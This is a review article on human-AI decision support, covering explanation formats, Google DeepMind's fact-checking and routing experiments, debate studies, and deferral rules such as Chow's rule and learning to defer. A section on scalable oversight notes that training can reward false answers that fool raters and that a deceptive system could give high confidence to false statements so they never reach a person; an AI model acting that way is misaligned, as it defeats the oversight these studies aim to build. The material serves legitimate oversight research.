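Counterfactuals may be more useful to loan applicants, who want to know how to get a different answer, than to doctors, who want to know whether the answer they have is right. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found that counterfactuals helped people see how to change an outcome but could leave them worse at predicting what the system would do than people given no explanation. One possible reason is that people concentrated on the few features they could change. *Features of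 Explainability* (2022) reports earlier findings that what-if explanations improved performance on prediction and diagnosis tasks, but not appreciably more than other explanations did.

### Therapists and lay people judging stroke patients

A counterfactual could still help a doctor by prompting a second look at the case. Lee and Chew (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* with seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years of experience, and ten students with none. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and judged how fully the patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning the trunk.

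Every participant used two versions of the system. The first showed the AI's score and a chart of the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three features that most influenced the score, such as the range of elbow movement. The second added sentences saying how those features would have to change for the score to change. Lee and Chew restricted the changes to the important features and to ranges taken from patients' normal movements, to avoid suggesting infeasible changes. With each version, participants made eight decisions, first alone and then with the AI. The AI was right on three of the eight.

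| Final decisions with counterfactuals, compared with features alone | Therapists | Lay people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI scores followed | 11 fewer of 35 | 28 fewer of 50 | 39 fewer of 85 |
| Right AI scores rejected | 6 more of 21 | 4 more of 30 | 10 more of 51 |

The paper's headline figure, a 21% reduction in over-reliance, is actually the net gain in correct decisions (39 gained minus 10 lost, out of 136). By these counts, counterfactuals raised the recovery rate by 46 percentage points and lowered the agreement rate by 20. Together, these changes improve accuracy when the AI is usually wrong. If both carried over to other cases, the identity implies that counterfactuals would reduce accuracy once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time, and would reduce it by about 13 points if the AI was right 90% of the time.

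The counts may also exaggerate the effect. Lee and Chew separately measured how far people's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell after they saw wrong AI scores. Lay people lost 18.0 points with features and 14.0 with counterfactuals, and therapists lost 8.6 and 2.8. The four-point difference for lay people is hard to reconcile with 28 fewer errors in 50 decisions, unless their first judgements already differed between the two versions. The falls from those first judgements are closer to over-reliance in the strict sense, and they suggest that counterfactuals have a much smaller benefit.

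The average decision took 75 seconds with counterfactuals and 57 without. Participants found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and rated their trust in it at 45 out of 100 on average, compared with 74 for features alone. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating better calibrated, because the AI was right on only 37.5% of the cases. But a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, and a confusing display could also lower trust in a good system.

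The wording of a counterfactual can instead increase reliance. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value did not. The effect of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants.

### Explaining the difference from the person's own answer

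A *contrastive explanation* compares two answers to the same case, for example by explaining why the AI chose one treatment over another. Unlike a counterfactual, it doesn't change the case. To be useful, the comparison should include the answer the person had in mind. If a doctor is inclined towards drug B and the AI recommends drug A, a list of everything in favour of A may not include the one consideration the doctor missed.

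Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built contrastive explanations by predicting people's mistakes. They trained one model on an expert's choices and another on lay people's unaided choices. For each case, the program compared the AI's recommendation with the lay model's most likely answer that differed from it, and identified where each was better. GPT-4 turned the differences into prose.

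The task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, inactive, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The screen showed that many people would choose resistance training for her and that the AI suggested pilates. The explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates would do more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for pilates without mentioning resistance training.

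The researchers analysed data from 628 people, who answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned form of support, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on 71.4% of the middle questions.

| Support on the middle questions | Accuracy with support | Wrong AI advice followed | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 30% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
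| Contrast with predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen contrasts with a predicted answer scored significantly higher on the final questions than those who had seen ordinary explanations, by eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five. People who had seen the AI's choice contrasted with a random exercise scored 41%, but the difference between their score and that of the predicted-contrast group could be due to chance. Contrasts with people's own first answers did not significantly beat ordinary explanations, and people who received them felt less competent and less free in their choices.

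The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues removed people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but they describe applying that rule only to the groups with AI, which could have made those groups look better. The comparison between kinds of explanation is not affected in the same way, because the rule covered all of them.

Contrasts did not help people catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people with any form of AI support gave the right answer 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. This is partly because, in this study, the predicted alternative was also wrong whenever the AI was, and usually worse, so the comparison never pointed to the right answer. The benefit was in learning, which the researchers measured only minutes later, in members of the public doing a single task. It is unknown whether doctors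 would learn in the same way, or still remember a month later.

### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Contrastive explanations still justify the AI's choice. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces an answer and justifies it. Prudence asks what you propose, tells you what counts for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence and calls this approach *evaluative AI*, or hypothesis-driven support.

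The argument draws on research into how experts decide. They tend to form a few likely hypotheses by intuition and then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation interrupts this process and can fix their attention on one hypothesis too early. Miller limits the proposal to medium- and high-stakes decisions that people are accountable for and have time to explore. It would suit a difficult diagnosis better than a queue of 200 routine scans.

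Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of it with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, the program calculated the *weight of evidence* for each price range:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false).

Suppose 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20% of the rest. Being old is then evidence for the hypothesis that a house is low-priced, with a weight of log(60/20) = log 3, or about 1.1. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and the third could see the evidence for all three price ranges. The AI was right on half of the 12 houses.

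| | Prediction with its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability people gave and what turned out to be true, was significantly better when people saw evidence on every price range. That group also took no longer than the others. But much of the advantage depends on the AI being wrong half the time. The evidence group agreed with the AI's wrong answers about 21 percentage points less often than the prediction group did, and with its correct answers about seven points less often. Even if every avoided error had become a correct answer, showing the prediction would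 have led to higher accuracy with an AI that was right more than about 76% of the time.

Hiding the prediction also does not remove the AI's errors, because the same model produces the evidence. When all hypotheses start out equally likely, the model predicts the one with the largest total weight, so a careful reader could work out the prediction. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. For one house, the evidence pointed firmly to a medium price and everyone chose it, but the actual price was high.

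In a later experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) found no difference in performance between the two approaches. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell cases apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. Recommendations led people to require less evidence, which changed the kinds of errors they made. Experts were just as susceptible as novices. In cancer screening, requiring less evidence would mean fewer missed cancers and more false alarms, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

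### What happened with doctors in intensive care

Evidence from professionals gives little reason to expect a new explanation format to fix over-reliance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews clinical studies and concludes that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which explanations increased lay people's bias towards the AI, while experienced physicians were more resistant to its errors.

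In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how such information enters a doctor's thinking. They observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each physician considered four difficult cases, three with different AI displays and one without AI. The displays combined eight kinds of information, or cues, including a patient's unusual features, predicted risks, what other doctors had done, and a recommended plan.

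Physicians considered an option more often when the AI display mentioned it. Every AI display for one patient named diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered the drugs and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. Unusual features also prompted further thought. Four of the five physicians who saw a warning about another patient's history of heart-valve disease spent extra time checking whether it still mattered. The researchers saw no influence from the list of typical features, which resembles an ordinary feature explanation.

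Some displays let physicians select a treatment and see the predicted risk for similar patients who had received it. One physician compared the predicted deaths with and without diuretics and chose the drugs on that basis. Treating this comparison as causal could harm patients. Doctors do not assign treatments at random, so patients who received diuretics may have been less ill in ways the records do not capture. A lower death rate among them does not establish that the drugs would help the next patient.

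When a recommendation surprised them, several physicians thought of new reasons to support it and then followed it. They may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have rationalised the AI's advice. The study did not measure whether the decisions were better, so it cannot distinguish the two. The physicians disliked plans they considered unrealistic and the lack of information about the plans they had in mind. Some wanted to form their own impression before seeing any cues.

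Extra material takes effort to read, even when it is relevant. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI demands more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. One response is to show this material only when it is most likely to matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations that argued against the AI's answer. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than if they had seen none.

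## Showing evidence without a verdict: Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

When Le and colleagues hid the AI's prediction about house prices, participants still saw evidence that the same model had weighed. An AI that searches the web can offer more independent evidence by showing passages that other people wrote. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether such passages help people check facts, and whether showing the AI's own conclusion beside them makes a difference.

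The material was 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, could search the web while judging whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated every sentence, and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

The AI checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on examples written by skilled raters. It worked in five steps:

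1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotes. A program confirmed that each one matched the search results word for word.
4. Explain whether the quotes support each claim.
5. Give an overall verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is.

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs with that verdict became its confidence. If 24 of 33 outputs were "accurate", the confidence was 0.73. With only two possible verdicts, it could not fall below 0.5. This method measures consistency, so a checker that made the same mistake every time would have a confidence of 1. On these sentences, however, confidence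 matched accuracy fairly well.

### Handing over the uncertain sentences

In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without AI help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of the five or so people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7%. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the AI decided every sentence on which its confidence was above 0.62 and the majority vote decided the other 280. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, significantly above the AI's own score. On those 280 sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time, so the gain was

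280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 0.146 × 10.8 points ≈ 1.6 points.

That is about 30 more correct answers. The AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, so it made about 125 errors that no person would see. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences sent to them correctly, overall accuracy could not have passed 93.5%.

The researchers picked the 0.62 threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

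### Ten conditions for the hard sentences

The AI was worse at checking the 280 sentences than the people it was supposed to help, so its help could easily have made their answers less accurate. Jain and colleagues compared one group without help and nine groups that each saw a different display, with different participants in each group. The displays drew on five parts of the checker's output: search results, selected quotes (the evidence), reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a simple form of debate, made up of two complete outputs from the checker, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

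The table shows the accuracy of individual participants. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the group without help. Every display with evidence also included the search results.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
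| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower | No clear change |
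| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The middle columns show the agreement and recovery rates, although some groups never saw the AI's answer. The 45% figure follows from the other two numbers in its row by the accounting identity.

Evidence was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by eight points when the AI was right and caused no measurable drop when the AI was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by almost 15 points when the AI was right, but lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on four in ten of these sentences, the losses cancelled most of the gains.

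A quote can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues reproduce a sample output that checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. One quote gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, and another gives the content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. If the AI had concluded from these quotes that strawberries were a poor source, a person who saw only the quotes could have compared the two numbers and disagreed, while a person who also saw the verdict might not have compared them.

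In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found some support for the idea that people check less when an explanation is available. In their experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, with two source documents one click away. People who saw no explanation opened both documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. But the groups that saw an explanation were no more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Every group saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment didn't test the effect of hiding it.

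The strawberry example also points to a weakness in how Jain and colleagues defined an AI error. They counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if its quotes were accurate and relevant. Their result therefore does not show that misleading evidence is harmless. An AI that quoted only one side could mislead people without stating a verdict. The researchers suggest that future work assess the intermediate steps separately.

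The advantage of evidence is also statistically fragile. The comparison with no help gave p = .023, but it was one of nine such comparisons. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would give a p-value that low about 19% of the time. Evidence significantly beat the debate display and the display of verdict and confidence, but not the other six. In some conditions, the researchers also offered a bonus for getting at least 80% of ratings right. Among participants offered the bonus, 72.4% of ratings were correct with evidence and 68.9% without help, a difference that could be chance. The bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts.

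As with the puzzles, the ranking depends on the AI's accuracy. At these rates, showing reasoning and verdicts would have helped more than showing evidence if the AI had been right on more than about 74% of the sentences. So when a hospital or newsroom decides which cases to hand to people, it also changes which display will help them most.

### Practised raters no longer benefited

To combine evidence with majority voting, Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence, so they repeated the evidence condition and opened it to all previous participants. With the AI deciding the confident cases and the raters' majority vote deciding the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, the paper's headline result. At a threshold of 0.62, that result implies that the majority vote was right on about 85% of the 280 hard sentences, compared with 71.3% in the first wave.

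This improvement can't all be credited to the evidence, because the first-wave raters had no help and were also new to the task, whereas many in the new group had practised. A later wave separated the effect of evidence from that of practice by running a fresh group without help alongside three groups with different displays. By then, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, and from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% on the 280 hard ones.

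| Majority votes used for the 280 hard sentences (later wave) | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| None: the AI decides everything | 87.7% |
| People without AI help | 90.3% |
| People with evidence | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a meaningful difference, and the fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%, from 74.1% without help (p = .004). Practised raters may find the same web pages themselves, so the AI's quotes would help them little, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them.

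Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target" and that designers will have to change the form of help as people improve. The data fit that account but do not prove that practice caused the change. The later wave did not follow a fixed group of people over time. Participants could join several of its conditions, and some had experience from other fact-checking projects. People who were good at the task or enjoyed it may also have been more likely to return.

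The routing result is better supported than the evidence result. In both the first and later waves, handing uncertain sentences to people without AI help beat the AI alone. The gain in the later wave was 2.6 points, most of the 3.6-point headline gain. Without routing, people who judged every sentence with AI help still did worse than the AI.

### A rehearsal for supervising more capable AI

DeepMind is also interested in this task because of how AI systems are trained. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if raters can't recognise a false answer, training can reward a system for false answers that sound right. Jain and colleagues call the use of AI to help people judge AI *amplified oversight*, and want methods that still work when the systems are more capable than the people who supervise them.

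Such methods are difficult to test directly because nobody could reliably score the answers. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described a way around this, using an AI that is better at fact-checking than online raters but worse than trained fact-checkers. The raters stand in for future people supervising a stronger system, and the fact-checkers supply the correct answers. Researchers can then measure how far a protocol raises the raters towards the fact-checkers' level. Bridgers chose factual accuracy because it is a real safety problem with more objective answers than questions of preference or quality.

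The stand-in is imperfect because routing relied on an identifiable group of sentences that ordinary people judged better than the AI did. A system that surpassed people everywhere would leave no such group. The checker was also meant to get the facts right. A deceptive system could express high confidence in false statements, which would then never reach a person.

The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, and progress since then has already left people less room to contribute. Jain also led *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which tested routing with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The AI answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority vote of online raters was right on 49.9%. Routing raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain that could be due to chance.

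People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to finding those questions. On three sets of questions about deception, it did no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini scored 98.3%, and the researchers left that set out of the routing test because there was almost nothing to correct. Both studies used members of the public, and experts might contribute more on the specialist questions.

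### Debate in which each side can reply

The two opposing outputs in the DeepMind experiment were a weak version of debate. Neither responded to the other, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. The display also had twice as much text as the next longest one. Participants' accuracy barely changed whether the AI was right or wrong, so many of them may have ignored it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller version in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words, and could respond to what the other had written in earlier rounds. Participants chose a statement before the debate and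 again after reading it. In a comparison condition, participants could question a single copy, which was equally likely to defend the true or the false statement.

| Form of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = .028), but the low starting score makes it look more impressive than it is. Random guessing would also have raised accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people answered correctly after the debate, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so the final score is not clearly better than guessing. The single-adviser group started ten points higher, so comparing final scores is fairer than comparing improvements. With groups this small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could be chance.

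Combining several people's answers gave stronger results. When Carro and colleagues weighted group votes by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with more data. In the study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. The AI systems cited sources and answered participants' questions over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. A single adviser was most harmful when it argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the true one. Only 49.3% of those judgements were still right at the end.

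Neither study included a group that saw the sources without the arguments, so neither can show whether debate is better than evidence alone. Both also designed their single adviser to be wrong about half of the time, which makes it a poor stand-in for a good fact-checking system. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. If so, debate could add less for DeepMind's participants, who could search the web for themselves, unlike the judges in either study.

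## Which cases the AI decides and which it hands over: an economists' fact-checking experiment

DeepMind's researchers chose their confidence threshold by trial and error, but a designer who knows how bad an error is compared with a handover can calculate one in advance.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The classical method is a rule that Chow published in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none, and handing a case to someone else carries a penalty of *c*. If the AI puts the probability of "yes" at *x*, the expected penalty is 1 − *x* for answering yes and *x* for answering no. The AI gives the likelier answer if its expected penalty is below *c*, and otherwise hands the case over. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2. The AI then answers yes when *x* is above 0.8 and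 no when it is below 0.2, and hands over everything in between. With two possible answers, the likelier one is wrong at most half of the time, so the AI would never hand over a case if *c* were above 0.5.

The rule needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were far off.

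Chow's rule also gives every handover the same penalty, although people are better at some cases than at others. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and the AI is 75% sure about a blurred scan of a kind that doctors get right only 60% of the time. It is 90% sure about a scan with an old surgical scar, which doctors get right 98% of the time. Chow's rule hands over the blurred scan and keeps the one with the scar, but accuracy would be higher if it did the reverse.

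*Learning to defer* replaces the fixed penalty for handing over a case with the person's chance of being wrong on it. The AI hands over a case when the person is less likely than the AI to make an error. Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train such a system in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The training data include an expert's answers as well as the correct ones. Training always pushes the model towards the correct answer, and it also rewards the model for handing over cases the expert got right.

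An AI can use its confidence alone to choose which cases to hand over if the next decision-maker is equally accurate on every case, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows for pairs of models. Confidence alone can fail if the next decision-maker is a specialist who does well on only some cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the comparison to experts whose reliability changes over time, as it might with practice or fatigue.

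### Accuracy at each probability

A person's accuracy also depends on what the AI shows them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this with a single curve, *V*(*x*), the chance that a person decides a yes-or-no case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of *x*. If *V*(0.7) is 0.75, people who see "70% likely to be true" judge 75% of such claims correctly. The curve combines the effects of people's knowledge, biases and effort, so the designer doesn't have to model each one.

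On the same claims, the AI alone would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two numbers. The designer should therefore automate a case when

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*).

People who used the AI's probability perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always choose the answer it rated more likely. Automation therefore helps only when people give the probability too little weight.

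In the following example, all the values are invented. An AI assesses 1,000 claims:

| AI's probability that the claim is true | Claims | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people who see the probability, *V*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 90% | 80% |

Of 1,000 claims, the AI alone gets 780 right, and people who see its probabilities get 752 right. If the AI decides the 600 claims it is confident about and people decide the other 400, together they get 812 right.

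The designer could also hide the probabilities on those 400 claims. People would then know only that half of the claims are true, as if they saw 0.5 every time. If *V*(0.5) is 0.64, they get 256 right instead of 272, and the total falls to 796. But people may search harder without a hint. If *V*(0.5) is therefore 0.74, they get 296 right, and the total rises to 836.

With *V*(0.5) at 0.64, the curve is *convex* between 0.4 and 0.6, meaning that its value in the middle is below the average of the values on either side. Showing the exact probability is best wherever the curve is convex. With *V*(0.5) at 0.74, the curve is *concave* there, and merging the two probabilities into one works better. The same reasoning applies to a vague message such as "likely true", which replaces a range of probabilities with their average.

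Hiding information can help in practice. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which a more precise AI reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40% and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise one.

### Two rounds of true-or-false statements

The economists measured *V* in July 2024 with 1,501 American adults, who each judged 30 statements. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims based on Wikipedia text and tables, and about 65% of them were true. Participants saw a calibrated version of the probability that GPT-4o, without internet access, gave of each statement being true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned after each answer whether the statement was true.

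Participants judged 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have scored alone. When the AI's probability was 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. That gain was offset by the cases where the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, in which they would have done better by following the AI. The estimated curve was roughly convex, so the method's recommendation was to automate the confident cases and show people the exact probability on the rest.

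In September 2024, the researchers tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy. The test was demanding because the method had to predict the accuracy of displays that nobody had yet tried.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, people otherwise | The exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
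| AI if confident, people otherwise | The same figure, 57%, every time | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three figures: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | The overall share of true statements, 65% | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The recommended policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points (p < .001). Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could be chance (p = .44). The curve was nearly flat in the middle, so it made little difference whether people saw 40% or 60%. The researchers also calculated that an ideal statistical rule for combining each participant's own probability with the AI's could score 75.3%, so a more elaborate way of combining the two could add little.

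When people had to make every decision, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Showing that probability as one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact figure, so a red, yellow and green display might be enough.

The observed accuracy of the first two policies is partly calculated, because people judged only the statements that the AI handed over and the researchers added the AI's expected accuracy on the others. The method also overestimated the benefit of AI help when people decided everything. It predicted a gain of 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5, mostly because people without help did better than expected.

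Selective automation also saved time. People who judged every statement with the AI's probability spent an average of 45 seconds on each. Under the recommended policy, the average fell to 20 seconds, counting automated statements as zero.

### Too much faith in their own judgement

People can give an AI's probability too little weight because they distrust the AI or because they trust themselves too much. The second explanation fits this experiment better. Of the statements participants called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while making people give the AI's information its proper weight would add only 0.1.

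Agarwal, Moehring and others found in an earlier study that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. Training that helps online participants judge their own limits might therefore do little for radiologists.

People also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement the AI gave a probability of 1 than on one it gave 0.5. The researchers estimated that this only modestly harmed the quality of people's own judgements, mostly on statements the AI considered likely to be false.

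### When the person and the AI share evidence

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it. This can fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, they have exactly the same information. If the AI shows 50% because that information gives no clue whether a statement is true, the person can only guess and is right half of the time. But a designer could also show 50% for a mixture of statements, half of which the information shows to be true and half false. The person would then get them all right, although the displayed probability is the same.

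In the experiment, people's unaided probabilities correlated only weakly with the AI's, at 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones. Even this small overlap probably explains why people without help did better than predicted, because the statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people. The judgments of a radiologist and an AI that read the same scan may overlap much more, so a hospital should test its chosen display directly before relying on a curve measured with a different one.

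The economists could also use the curve to estimate what happens as AI improves. In a 2026 revision, they kept the human curve from 2024 and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy handed 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. If people made every decision with Sol's probabilities in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

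Even this small human contribution is uncertain. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that in 12 the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous. The estimate also assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

### What to say at the handover

When an AI hands over a case, the designer must decide whether to tell the person that it did so and whether to reveal what it would have answered. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested both choices with 198 people, who looked for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The AI handed over about 1% of all images, those with scores in a range where it was less likely than a person to be right. The researchers chose 80 of these, half of which the AI had judged correctly, and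 each participant saw 20 with each type of message.

| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | 56–57% (calculated) |
| Both | About 59% (calculated) |

Telling people that the AI had deferred made them more accurate, and showing its prediction made them less accurate. Both effects were statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult, but they did not measure effort.

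The prediction did harm because the images that were hard for people tended to be hard for the AI too. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so its prediction changed few answers then, but when it was wrong, more people would have answered correctly without it and could be misled. Compared with no message, the prediction raised the agreement rate by 5.1 percentage points and lowered the recovery rate by 8.7. At those rates, the gains and losses would have cancelled out if the AI had been right on 63% of the images. It was right on 57.7% of all the images it handed over, so in ordinary use the prediction would probably lower accuracy by less than a point.

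In the economists' experiment, showing the AI's probability had almost no effect on the statements it handed over, whereas here showing the prediction did harm. The form of the message may explain the difference. People can easily tell from a probability of 45% that the AI is unsure, but not from "No animal present". Neither experiment gives a designer much reason to show the AI's answer on a case it has handed over.

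The benefit of announcing the handover is less certain than the table suggests. Participants did not know that the AI had deferred on every image, and the notice appeared on only half of them, so it seemed to single out the hard ones. In a real system, every image that reached a reviewer would carry the notice, and people might soon stop paying attention to it.

A handover can also mislead people when it covers only part of a case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each condition has its own treatment. The AI gave a separate score for each condition. For one group of clinicians, the system replaced the AI's wrong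 scores, and a few right ones, with the words "the model defers to you". The table covers only the scores the system selected for replacement.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
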